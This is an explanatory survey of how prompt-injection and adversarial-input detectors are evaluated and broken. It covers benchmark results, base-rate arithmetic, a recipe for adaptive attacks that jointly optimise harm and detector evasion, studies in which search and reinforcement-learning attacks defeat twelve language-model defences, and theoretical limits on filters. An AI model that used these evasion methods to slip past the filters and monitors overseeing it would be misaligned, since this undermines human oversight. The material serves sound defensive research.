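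PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its score on that benchmark. Seeing the wording of attacks seems to have helped much less. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it had not, although the comparison is imprecise because only nine instructions were unseen. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, but 37.7% in BIPIA. Only these two detectors had enough published training data for Liu to search, so it is less certain that training data explains the scores of the other 13.

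Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, avoided this problem by training their own detectors on the same 694 prompts. They tested the detectors on prompts from the same sources and on three unrelated collections. For each test set, the table shows the detector with the best macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the attack and benign classes) and the share of attacks it caught at a 5% false positive rate.

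| Test set | Best detector by macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa language model plus hand-written rules | 0.95 | 96% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa language model | 0.75 | 52% |
| Injections and benign prompts with trigger words | Word frequencies | 0.81 | 54% |
| Separate injection benchmark | Text embeddings plus hand-written rules | 0.73 | 24% |

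A different detector did best each time, and even the best ones caught far fewer attacks outside the training sources. The training set was small and mixed direct harmful requests with injections, so larger and better-matched data might reduce the drop. But an off-the-shelf scanner not trained by the researchers was just as inconsistent. It caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate on the trigger-word set, but outperformed the other detectors compared with it on the separate benchmark.

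The study also shows that a small test set cannot measure low false-alarm rates precisely. The set from the training sources had only 40 benign prompts, so one false alarm was a rate of 2.5%. A 1% limit therefore allowed no false alarms, and a 5% limit allowed two. RoBERTa alone caught 55% of the attacks under the 1% limit and 96% under the 5% limit.

### What a 1% false positive rate means

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

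95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More generally, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alarms only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,500 benign inputs. Confirming such a low rate takes a very large test. If a detector flags none of n independent benign examples, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,533 benign τ-bench outputs, but its false positive rate could still be 0.2%. At that rate, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real.

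A 1% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but it is more serious if each alarm stops an agent. An agent that reads 20 tool outputs per task would hit at least one false alarm in 18% of its tasks. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, including a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

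If an attacker learns to evade the detector and the true positive rate falls from 95% to 5%, alarms per million inputs fall from 10,094 to 10,004. A defender watching the number of alarms would probably not notice.

### How to run an adaptive test

A static test set is a fixed collection of known attacks. Nobody chose those attacks to target this detector, so the test cannot reveal a drop in the detector's performance against attacks designed to evade it. An adaptive test searches for attacks that would cause such a drop.

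1. State the threat model, including whether the attacker sees the detector's score, only its verdict, or nothing.
2. Find what the defence depends on. This might be a word, a reconstruction error or the agreement of two models. The tester then asks how an attack could have the value that the detector expects of a benign input.
3. Optimise against the protected model and the detector together. If s(x) is the suspicion score of input x and t is the threshold, the tester can search for an x that minimises

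   attack loss(x) + λ × max(0, s(x) − t)

An adaptive test searches for an input that minimises an attack loss plus a detection term weighted by λ. The attack loss is small when the model does what the attacker wants. The detection term is zero once the input passes the detector, and λ sets how much evasion counts in the search. The tester then checks that the attack still does harm, because a scam that nobody understands or a program that no longer runs is a failed attack, even if the detector passes it. Finally, the tester reports the joint result at a fixed false positive rate, counting an attempt as a success only if the same input does harm and gets past the detector.

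The number of attempts that both do harm and pass the detector can be much lower than the number that do either. If 60 of 100 attempts do harm and 50 pass the detector, between 10 and 50 do both. Kalita and Singh's most evasive images, for example, mostly failed as attacks. Holding the false positive rate fixed also matters, because a detector that flags everything would stop every attack.

### How researchers learned to test defences

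Researchers worked out much of this procedure by breaking one another's defences against adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the published detection methods they tested by adapting the attack's objective to each detector. The detectors relied on properties that their designers thought all adversarial examples had. Carlini and Wagner found images that lacked those properties and still fooled the classifier.

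*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why some defences resisted even attackers with full access to the model. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. A defence that rounds pixel values or adds randomness can make the gradient useless while leaving the model just as easy to fool. Of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, seven had this effect. The researchers could often restore a usable gradient by averaging over the randomness or by replacing the step that disrupted the gradient with a smooth approximation. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

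By 2020, many designers were trying to run adaptive tests on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke 13 recently published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They concluded that no single automatic attack would be enough, because the attack has to be tailored to the defence.

When a designer's attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check for weak attacks. It modifies the defended network slightly so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed changes. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to be informative. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this check, while stronger attacks that broke those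 defences passed it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers studying language models had largely forgotten these lessons. Many tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence. The team attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the model's instructions, for example by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request.
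- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign retrain the model.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that screen text separately from the model.
- DataSentinel, the known-answer detector, and MELON test whether untrusted text changes a model's behaviour.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, applying to each defence the one or two they expected to work best. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose replacement words. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacking language model on the scores of its earlier attempts. Search attacks keep a pool of promising injections and use a language model to improve them. The fourth family consists of attacks written by people.

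Most designers of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table compares a single fixed attack template with the search attack for the defences tested on AgentDojo. The defences protect Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
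|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing any defence on that model with that template would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate, whether or not the defence worked. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

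The other defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from 2% in its designers' tests. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past DataSentinel every time while redirecting the protected model to a different task. These percentages are not comparable across defences because the attacker's goal varied. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a chosen phrase.

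MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the untrusted text as the cause. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON reached a 76% success rate by finding injections that happened to take effect only in the normal run. When the attacker knew how MELON worked and deliberately searched for such injections, the success rate was 95%.

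Of the four filters, PIGuard reduced the search attack's success the most, but with PIGuard in place Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. With a threshold that allowed normal use, PIGuard would probably stop fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues also state that their attacks still worked when several filters were stacked, but they give no figures for any combination, so this is weak evidence.

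In the table, Spotlighting still gave some protection against the search attack, cutting its success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Chance would be unlikely to produce a difference that large in 80 scenarios. The team expects a bigger search budget to close much of this gap, but did not test that. The team also left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would necessarily fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

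The automatic scores in these tests were not always reliable. In an early attempt on StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the protected model likely to echo it. This raised the score without testing the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the same kinds of systems. In the 29 scenarios used to test both the competitors and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries.

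Comparing hundreds of people with a single run of a search program favours the people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is more useful for showing how misleading a failed attack can be. In about nine of the 29 scenarios, someone relying only on the search would have reported that the defence held when people had already broken it.

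### How much help should the tester give the attacker?

Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the filters' confidence scores and up to 800 attempts per scenario. Someone planting a prompt injection in a stranger's calendar may get one attempt and never learn the score. The measured success rate could therefore overstate the risk from such an attacker.

For some detectors the help is realistic. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as necessary before sending anything. The search also needed far fewer than 800 attempts in most cases. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one. (These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.)

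Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave the attacker a much smaller budget. They tested agents that browse the web for a user, on 360 mock pages with misleading pop-ups. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could revise the pop-up at most ten times based on the defence's responses. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as entering a password or downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both across ten defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that also receive a list of page elements.

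Part of this success may come from the design of the pages. The pop-ups looked like ordinary website notices, and the screenshot did not show the address behind the button. A detector that sees only the screenshot has little evidence to use, however the attacker words the notice. The average therefore combines the effect of adapting the attack with the effect of hiding the evidence. Zhang and colleagues also found that pages optimised against one agent worked unchanged on others, so an attacker could practise on one agent and then attack another without feedback from the second.

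Many attackers will not adapt, and detectors can stop some of them. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success on Gemini from 30% to 0%, and the best detector in Liu's study caught most known attacks with almost no false alarms. There is mixed evidence that a detector can also make attacks harder for people who do adapt. In one competition task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, and 0.4% with it, but on one of the six models in that task, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON. In a separate task, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it on five of six models, perhaps because participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

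How much a detector reduces real harm depends on how many attackers adapt to it, and none of these studies measured that. Developers can at least report the success rates of static and adaptive attacks separately, so users can judge which kind is closer to the attacks they face.

### Detectors that combine several signals

A defender might hope that an attacker who controls one signal will struggle to control several. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) built a detector of unusual and adversarial images from three signals that any trained classifier can supply. The first measures whether the classifier's raw outputs look atypical. The second estimates how small a change would alter the classifier's decision, and the third measures how much its prediction changes when someone flips or crops the image. The combined score gives more weight to whichever signal is most abnormal for a given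 image.

Against ten standard attacks on four classifiers, the TriScore detector had the best average AUROC of 16 methods on every classifier. But its AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.72, and TriScore led the next best method by less than 0.02. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have to flag 71% to 89% of clean ones. All ten attacks targeted only the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard also tried an attack aimed at TriScore and state that the detector is not robust to it, so they limit their claim to attackers who ignore the detector. Images made to evade TriScore often evaded several of the simpler detectors too.

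Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, report a detector that did hold up against an adaptive attack. It runs two models on the same driving scene. One draws boxes around objects, and the other outlines their shapes. An object counts as consistent if both models find it in the same place and give it the same label. If c₁ and c₂ are the shares of each model's objects that have a match, the consistency score is

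C = 2c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score suggests an attack.

When an attack targeted one model in a pair, the best pairs detected it with an AUROC of 0.999, and all 30 pairs tested scored above 0.85. Surprisingly, the best pairs combined models with similar designs. An attack on one usually damaged the other too, but the two made different mistakes.

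Chen and colleagues then attacked both models in one pair together and added a term that rewarded agreement between their outputs. The table shows the average consistency score and each model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Accuracy, boxes | Accuracy, outlines | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Box model only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Outline model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
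| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack ruined both models' output and made the results more consistent, but they were still far less consistent than on clean images. Even with nearly all the weight in the search on consistency, the detector's AUROC was 0.95.

This is better evidence than TriScore's main results provide, but the attack had limits. It used one standard gradient method with 40 steps. It also optimised the similarity between the two models' preliminary outputs, which the models filter before reporting any objects, rather than the consistency score itself. Raising that similarity may not raise the score by much, and the researchers see room to improve this part of the attack. A control like the one Zimmermann and colleagues proposed would help show whether the attack could find consistent wrong outputs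 where they exist.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can also miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. If every attacked image scored as more suspicious than exactly 95% of clean images, the AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold that flagged only 1% of clean images would catch none of the attacks.

The adaptive attack also tried to disrupt the whole scene, which is more than some attackers need. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, including a pedestrian. If an attacker could make both models miss only the pedestrian, the other nine objects would all match and the consistency score would be a perfect 1. If only one model missed the pedestrian, the score would be 0.95, still above the average for clean images. Removing a single object may be harder than disrupting everything, but this score would be little help in detecting it.

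## Are there limits that no detector can pass?

Breaking one detector in an adaptive test does not rule out that a better detector would work. Some limits apply to every detector because they depend only on how closely attacks resemble benign inputs.

### How far apart attacks and benign inputs are

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two kinds of input differ. It is the largest gap in how common any property is:

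TV = largest value of |P(E given attack) − P(E given benign)| over all properties E

Here E can be any property that an input either has or lacks. Suppose 40% of scam emails and 20% of genuine ones contain a link, and nothing else distinguishes them. The TV is then 0.2. TV ranges from 0, when the two kinds of input are identically distributed, to 1, when they never overlap.

Being flagged by a particular detector is also a property, so the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) cannot differ by more than TV:

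TPR ≤ FPR + TV

With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of benign inputs can catch at most 21% of attacks.

The same inequality limits AUROC, which is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. The curve has to stay below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises until it reaches 1. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

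If the total variation distance between two kinds of input is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derived this bound for detectors of AI-written text, but it holds for any two kinds of input.

The best detector often does worse than the bound. In the link example, the best rule is to flag emails with links, which gives a TPR of 40%, an FPR of 20% and an AUROC of 0.60. For an FPR of 1%, the detector could flag only one in twenty of the emails with links, and it would catch 2% of the scams, while the bound is 21%. A detector can reach that bound in a different case, where 20% of scams have a feature that genuine emails never have, 20% of genuine emails have a feature that scams never have, and the rest look the same.

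In general, the best detector's AUROC is at least (1 + TV)/2. The table combines this with the upper bound.

| TV | AUROC of the best detector | Most attacks it can catch at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 to 0.549 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.945 to 0.994 | 90% |

### What the attacker has to match

The bound holds however much training data or computing power the detector has, but it assumes that the detector classifies each input separately, using only its content.

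To bring TV close to zero, an attacker has to produce inputs that have every property, and every combination of properties, about as often as benign inputs do. Beating one detector is much easier, because the attacker only has to match the signal that detector uses. In most of the failures in earlier sections, such as the padded scam emails, the attacker did only this.

A detector's measured performance also gives a minimum for TV, since TV cannot be smaller than TPR − FPR. In one experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase AI-written news text five times in a row. One of the detectors looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. At a 1% FPR, its TPR fell from 99% to 26%. Against the same attack, a detector that OpenAI had trained on examples of human and AI text still caught 52%, so the TV for the paraphrases it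 judged was at least 0.51. The watermark detector therefore probably failed because paraphrasing removed its signal, and not because the text had become impossible to distinguish from human writing. (The comparison may flatter the trained detector, since Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that such detectors had seen the human articles in training.)

Nobody can measure TV directly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated a simplified version for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They sorted the model's word pieces into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. Larger models came closer to human web text. Grouping can hide differences but cannot create them, so the true TV may be much larger than these estimates.

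The bound also applies separately to each group of writers. If an attacker trains a model to imitate one group's style closely, a detector must either miss much of the model's text or wrongly flag many people in that group.

### Several inputs from one source

A defender who can collect many inputs from the same source can do much better, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues argued in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Suppose the defender in the link example has 200 emails from one sender. About 40 would contain links if the sender were genuine, and about 80 if the sender were a scammer. A defender who flagged every sender with more than 60 such emails would rarely be wrong.

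For n independent inputs, the probability of each kind of error is at most exp(−n × TV²/2). The TV between whole collections is therefore at least

1 − 2 exp(−n × TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.2 and 200 inputs, this is 0.96. Chakraborty and colleagues then treat the upper bound on AUROC as the score that the best detector achieves, which the link example contradicts. Their conclusion still holds, because the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the TV is 0.96.

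In one experiment, judging two texts at once instead of one raised the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier from 0.73 to 0.97. If the single-text classifier had been the best possible, adding a second text could have raised the AUROC to at most about 0.96. The single-text classifier may have made poor use of the information in each text, or the way the researchers paired the texts may have made the test easier.

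The number of inputs needed grows with 1/TV², so a TV ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many inputs. An attacker can exploit this by mixing in harmless messages. If only one in ten of a scammer's emails is a scam and the rest are indistinguishable from genuine mail, the TV falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the detector needs 20,000 emails instead of 200 for the same guarantee, by which time the scammer has sent 2,000 scams.

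Inputs from one source are also rarely independent. Chakraborty and colleagues show that related inputs still help, but the detector needs more of them. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are often correlated, and that a teacher cannot practically ask a student for several essays per assignment.

Collecting inputs doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one success, such as with a single phishing email or a prompt injection in a web page. With a total variation distance of 0.2 and a 1% false positive rate, a single malicious input gets through at least 79% of the time. If the attacker uses a new account for each attempt, the defender cannot tell which inputs belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply is therefore most useful against attackers who need to send many inputs from the same identity, such as a social media bot that posts every day.

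### Limits on computing time

Attacks can also differ from benign inputs in ways that would take a detector too long to compute. Language models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, which can produce only a limited set of sequences, so in principle their output is almost perfectly separable from human writing and TV is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that exploiting this would require working out the generator's hidden starting value, which no efficient detector can do. They prove that the AUROC bound still holds for efficient detectors, with a negligible correction.

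*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar gap to prove a limit on filters that screen prompts before a language model reads them. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message and are quick to create but slow to solve. Some models could solve such a puzzle and follow a harmful request inside, but a filter much faster than the model could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Hiding the request this way does not reduce the harm it can do.

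The result depends on a cryptographic assumption and shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived, and they give no evidence that models in use would solve puzzles like these. They also point out that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. The proof is a good reason to doubt any guarantee that a fast filter will stop every harmful prompt, but it is weak evidence about how often filters fail in practice.

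The limit also does not apply if the filter can run for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues respond that a defender with such a filter would have little reason to use the untrusted model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

### Is detection easier than classification?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect altered images than to classify them correctly. Designers of defences have often assumed that detection is easier, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a classifier has to give the right answer.

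In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
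2. If it rejects, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

Suppose images are single numbers, the original is 10, and the detector is robust up to a distance of 4. An attacker moves the image to 12, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 10 to 14 for a value the detector accepts. It will find one, because the range includes the original. The label will be correct, because everything in the range is within 4 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label.

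The classifier is impractical for real images because it must search an enormous number of possible pictures, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier should arouse suspicion, even if nobody could run that classifier.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. For example, one detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits, even though the attacks could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often have replaced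 the digit altogether. Most of the 14 evaluations used only fixed attacks, which would explain such good results.

Results from defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two between detection and classification. One classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and one detector guaranteed 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of size ε, though a computationally inefficient one. Detection is therefore easier by a factor of two in distance, and any further advantage would have to be in computing time.

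The proof applies only when the attacker's changes can be measured as a distance from an original input that has a correct label to recover. It does not apply directly to spam filters or prompt-injection detectors, because their attackers can write a new input from scratch.

### When imitation costs the attacker the harm

The definition of TV also helps defenders by limiting how far an attacker can lower it, because doing harm is itself a property that an input has or lacks. If 90% of attacks do some harm that no benign input does, the TV is at least 0.9, and the attacker can lower it below that only by making fewer attacks work.

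This reasoning fails when the same input can be harmful from one person and harmless from another. An AI-written essay could match what a student would have written, and a request to pay an invoice could be genuine or fraudulent. TV can then fall to zero without any loss to the attacker. The reasoning is also of little use when a detector cannot detect the harm because it measures a narrow signal or has too little time.

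For a detector with suspicion score s(x) and threshold t, the relevant quantity is

largest harm(x) among inputs x that the attacker can make with s(x) ≤ t

Detection can succeed if this quantity is small, which means that imitating benign inputs on the detector's signal must cost the attacker the harm.

Evading detection is much harder for some attacks than for others. Padding a scam email takes almost no effort. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of hiding stolen data in embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent documents, gives an even clearer example. Rotating all the lists together preserves their lengths and the distances between them. The study's detectors looked only at how the numbers were distributed, and they could not detect this rotation, whether or not the attacker knew about them.

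Paraphrasing AI-written text moderately reduces its quality. In Sadasivan and colleagues' main experiment, repeated paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked text that a detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well, falling to 61% after five rounds. One paraphrase turned an appendix operation into the removal of a cancer. Such errors would probably bother a student but might not bother a propagandist. The experiment used models that are now old, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect the loss of quality to shrink as paraphrasing models improve.

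### A robot's imagined future

In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) report a case where an attacker who evaded detection lost much of the attack's effect. They studied robot models that predict a short stretch of the future before acting. The attacker slightly alters the camera image to corrupt that prediction, which other software, such as a planner or a safety check, may then rely on. They measured corruption as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack.

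One detector checks a model's predicted frames using the model's own denoising step, which normally turns noise into realistic frames. The detector treats the predicted frames as unnatural if that step would change them a lot. An adaptive attacker searched for images that caused corruption while keeping the detector's score low.

| Weight on evasion | Corruption | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
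| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Chen, Ji and Guo conclude that the defence holds because an attacker must give up corruption to evade it. The table shows this trade-off, but it does not show that the defence holds. At a weight of 2, the detector was already inverted, and corruption was still 0.156, or 56% of its original level. That is well above 0.1, the level beyond which the researchers treated a prediction as untrustworthy in another test. Between the second and third rows, the attacks' average detector score must have matched that of clean predictions. Interpolation suggests that corruption at that point was about 0.19, or two thirds of the maximum. The table does not show how much corruption could get past the detector at a fixed false positive rate.

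The results come from four simulated tasks, and the perfect AUROC may not hold in a larger test. A safety gate built on a denoiser had an AUROC of 1.00 in a pilot with three cases and 0.771 in a test with 179. Corruption is also an imperfect measure of harm. Robots that kept correcting themselves from new camera images completed 96.6% of their tasks under a strong attack on their predictions, compared with 97.8% without one.

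Chen, Ji and Guo argue that the trade-off exists because corrupting a prediction makes it unnatural, and the detector measures unnaturalness. But a prediction can be wrong and still look natural, for instance if it shows the robot picking up the wrong object. When they tried to steer predictions towards a specific false future, the attack fooled a separate checking program in none of the eight cases where the target was a different scene, but in all five where it was the same scene with a different instruction. They do not report how well the denoising detector caught those five, which would have been a harder test of their explanation.

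The trade-off is therefore likely to apply to other attacks that must produce something abnormal to do harm, and less likely to apply to those whose harmful result looks ordinary. The perturbation-consistency attacks on image classifiers lost most of their success when they became hard to detect, but a fake photo is no less useful to a forger if an autoencoder rebuilds it badly.

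## Does training against an attacker make a detector robust?

Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered after retraining on padded spam, but nobody then searched for new padding to get past the retrained filters. A defender can make that search part of the training, so the detector learns from attacks aimed at it. The idea began with researchers who modelled spam filtering as a game.

### Spam filtering as a game

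Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assigned a cost to every change to a message and a value to every delivered spam message. In the simplest version, adding a word costs 1 and delivery is worth 20, so the spammer adds at most about 20 words. The spammer knows the filter's weights and makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, or sends the message unchanged if those changes would cost more than delivery is worth. This is the spammer's best response, meaning the most profitable move given the other player's move.

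The filter can then work backwards. When a message arrives, it asks which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one:

P(message | spam, after the attack) = sum of P(original | spam) over those originals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one spam message in 1,000 is a particular prize scam, and that the easiest way to disguise it is to add the words "meeting" and "attached". Before the spammer starts using the disguise, the disguised text makes up one in 100,000 genuine emails and one in a million spam messages, so an ordinary filter delivers it. Once the spammer starts using it, it makes up about one in 1,000 spam messages. That is 100 times its share of genuine mail, so a filter adjusted for the disguise blocks it.

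Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 genuine ones from a linguistics mailing list. They treated blocking a genuine email as ten times as bad as delivering a spam message. Without an attack, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages.

| What the spammer may do | Spam missed, original filter | Spam missed, adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
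| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter undid nearly all the damage from added words and blocked no genuine mail in those two tests. But the tests used exactly the attack it was designed to counter, by a spammer still trying to beat the original filter.

The same formula also creates a new weakness. It assumes that a spammer who can easily disguise the prize scam always will, so it gives the plain version zero probability of being spam. A spammer who went back to sending the plain version would get it delivered. Dalvi and colleagues mention only the benefit, that the filter blocks fewer genuine emails that look like spam.

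When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The filter learned to treat words the spammer added in one round as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both above that of an unadjusted filter.

### Choosing a rule that anticipates the response

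Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe Dalvi and colleagues' method as the first two moves of such a sequence: the attacker answers the filter, and the filter answers the attacker. A defender can instead choose a rule by asking how the attacker would respond to it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. The defender looks for detector weights w that minimise

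loss on benign inputs + loss on O(w, x), summed over the known attacks x

Here O(w, x) is the input the attacker would send instead of x if the detector had weights w. The attack changes whenever the weights change, which makes the problem much harder than ordinary training.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, consider malware that sends spam from infected computers, and a detector whose only signal is the number of emails each computer sends. Suppose infected computers send 1,000 emails a day and clean ones send at most 100. A threshold of 550, halfway between them, catches every infected computer until the attacker cuts the number to 550. If the defender then lowers the threshold to the new halfway point, 325, the attacker cuts the number to 325. A defender who anticipates these cuts, instead of reacting to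 each one, sets the threshold at 100 immediately. The malware can still evade detection, but only by sending a tenth as much spam.

Neither side then gains by changing its move, because a lower threshold would flag clean computers and sending more spam would expose the infected ones. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues study a version of the game where the attacker moves first, and use such end points to predict how well a detector will work in the long run. If the predicted performance is poor, the defender needs a different signal.

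### When honest people respond too

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to anyone who wants a favourable decision. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects students by the number of books in their homes, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

In this model, acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so people change their features if doing so costs less than 2. Suppose each extra book costs 0.02 units, so a family will buy up to 99. A school that wants the families who originally had more than 200 books can set the threshold at 300. A family with 201 books buys 99 more and gets in, while one with 150 would have to spend 3 units and doesn't try. The school admits the same families it would have admitted without gaming.

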